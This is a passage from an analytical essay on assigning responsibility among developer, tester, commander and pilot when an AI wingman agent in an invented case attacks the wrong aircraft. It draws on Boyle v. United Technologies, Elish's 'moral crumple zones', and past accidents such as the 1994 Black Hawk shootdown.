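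The developer answers for the fault and for describing it honestly. The fault occurs in about three of every 1,000 such attacks, so a squadron that orders 200 of them has about a 45% chance of seeing it at least once. Engineers who knew this and called the fault negligible would have misled their customer. In American courts the company might still escape liability for a bad design. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court case, a military contractor has a defence if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. Here the Air Force already knew, because its own pilot had reported the problem. But the first condition fits a learned policy badly, since nobody writes a precise specification for its individual decisions.

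The tester is responsible for the claims in the approval. Directive 3000.09 requires tests of later changes to confirm that critical safety features have not degraded, and the April update may have met that standard, since the fault was no worse than before. But a tester who knew of an open report about attacks on the wrong aircraft should have tested for the fault or stated plainly that nobody had. If the tester did state that, the commander is responsible for the decision to fly anyway.

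The commander has the most to answer for because they knew about the fault and had the power to act on it. Until June, the squadron could have banned attacks in which high ground might hide the target. It would have lost some chances to fire, and in a desperate battle the commander might reasonably have accepted the risk of allowing them. A commander who accepts that risk should say so in writing and warn the pilots. One who left the report unanswered may have neglected a duty, which is an offence under US military law even if no war crime took place.

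The directive requires tests to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram an AI system, but it doesn't set a deadline for correcting a reported fault. In this case, the fault could last from March to June even if everyone followed the directive.

### Moral crumple zones and command responsibility

The investigation would probably begin with Brandt, whose voice is on the recording ordering the attack. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human in a complex automated system can absorb the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and its makers, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

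One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving a confused crew to fly by hand. The crew made serious errors, but blaming "pilot error" leaves out how the automation had shaped their training and then returned control to them when the sensors failed.

A later accident fits the idea even better. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, while the safety driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been looking away from the road, so she was partly at fault. But Uber had chosen to put one person in the car instead of two and to rely on that person to stay attentive for hours at a time, which people are known to be bad at.

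A military reply to Elish is that armed forces already assign responsibility upwards. A commander answers for what the unit does, even without being present or controlling each action. This tradition suits AI wingmen well because the commander decides which agent flies, for which tasks and with which pilots. In a company, it is less clear whom to hold to account.

The reply is right about who ought to answer, but the legal doctrine of command responsibility covers less than the tradition. It makes commanders criminally liable if they knew, or should have known, that subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. An agent is not a subordinate in this sense and can't commit a crime. If Brandt committed no crime either, the doctrine wouldn't apply, and a prosecutor would have to rely on the commander's own orders or neglect.

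Responsibility is also harder to assign in practice than the tradition suggests. In April 1994, two US F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The lead pilot misidentified the helicopters, and the wingman's ambiguous radio call sounded like confirmation. Controllers in a radar aircraft who should have known about the helicopters did not intervene, and the Army and Air Force had not coordinated their flights properly. Only one person, an officer aboard the radar aircraft, faced a court martial, which acquitted him. The blame was spread across so many people that no one bore much of it, rather than all falling on the nearest human, as Elish's idea might suggest.

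Both outcomes are possible with CCA, and the best protection against either is a record made before the accident. Each fault report should go to the vendor, the testers and a named commander, who then has to restrict the agent or sign for the risk by a fixed date. Pilots should see the open reports before they fly, and should be able to refuse a task that depends on a known fault. Under this procedure, the commander in the invented case would have had to decide in March, and Brandt would have had a warning in May.
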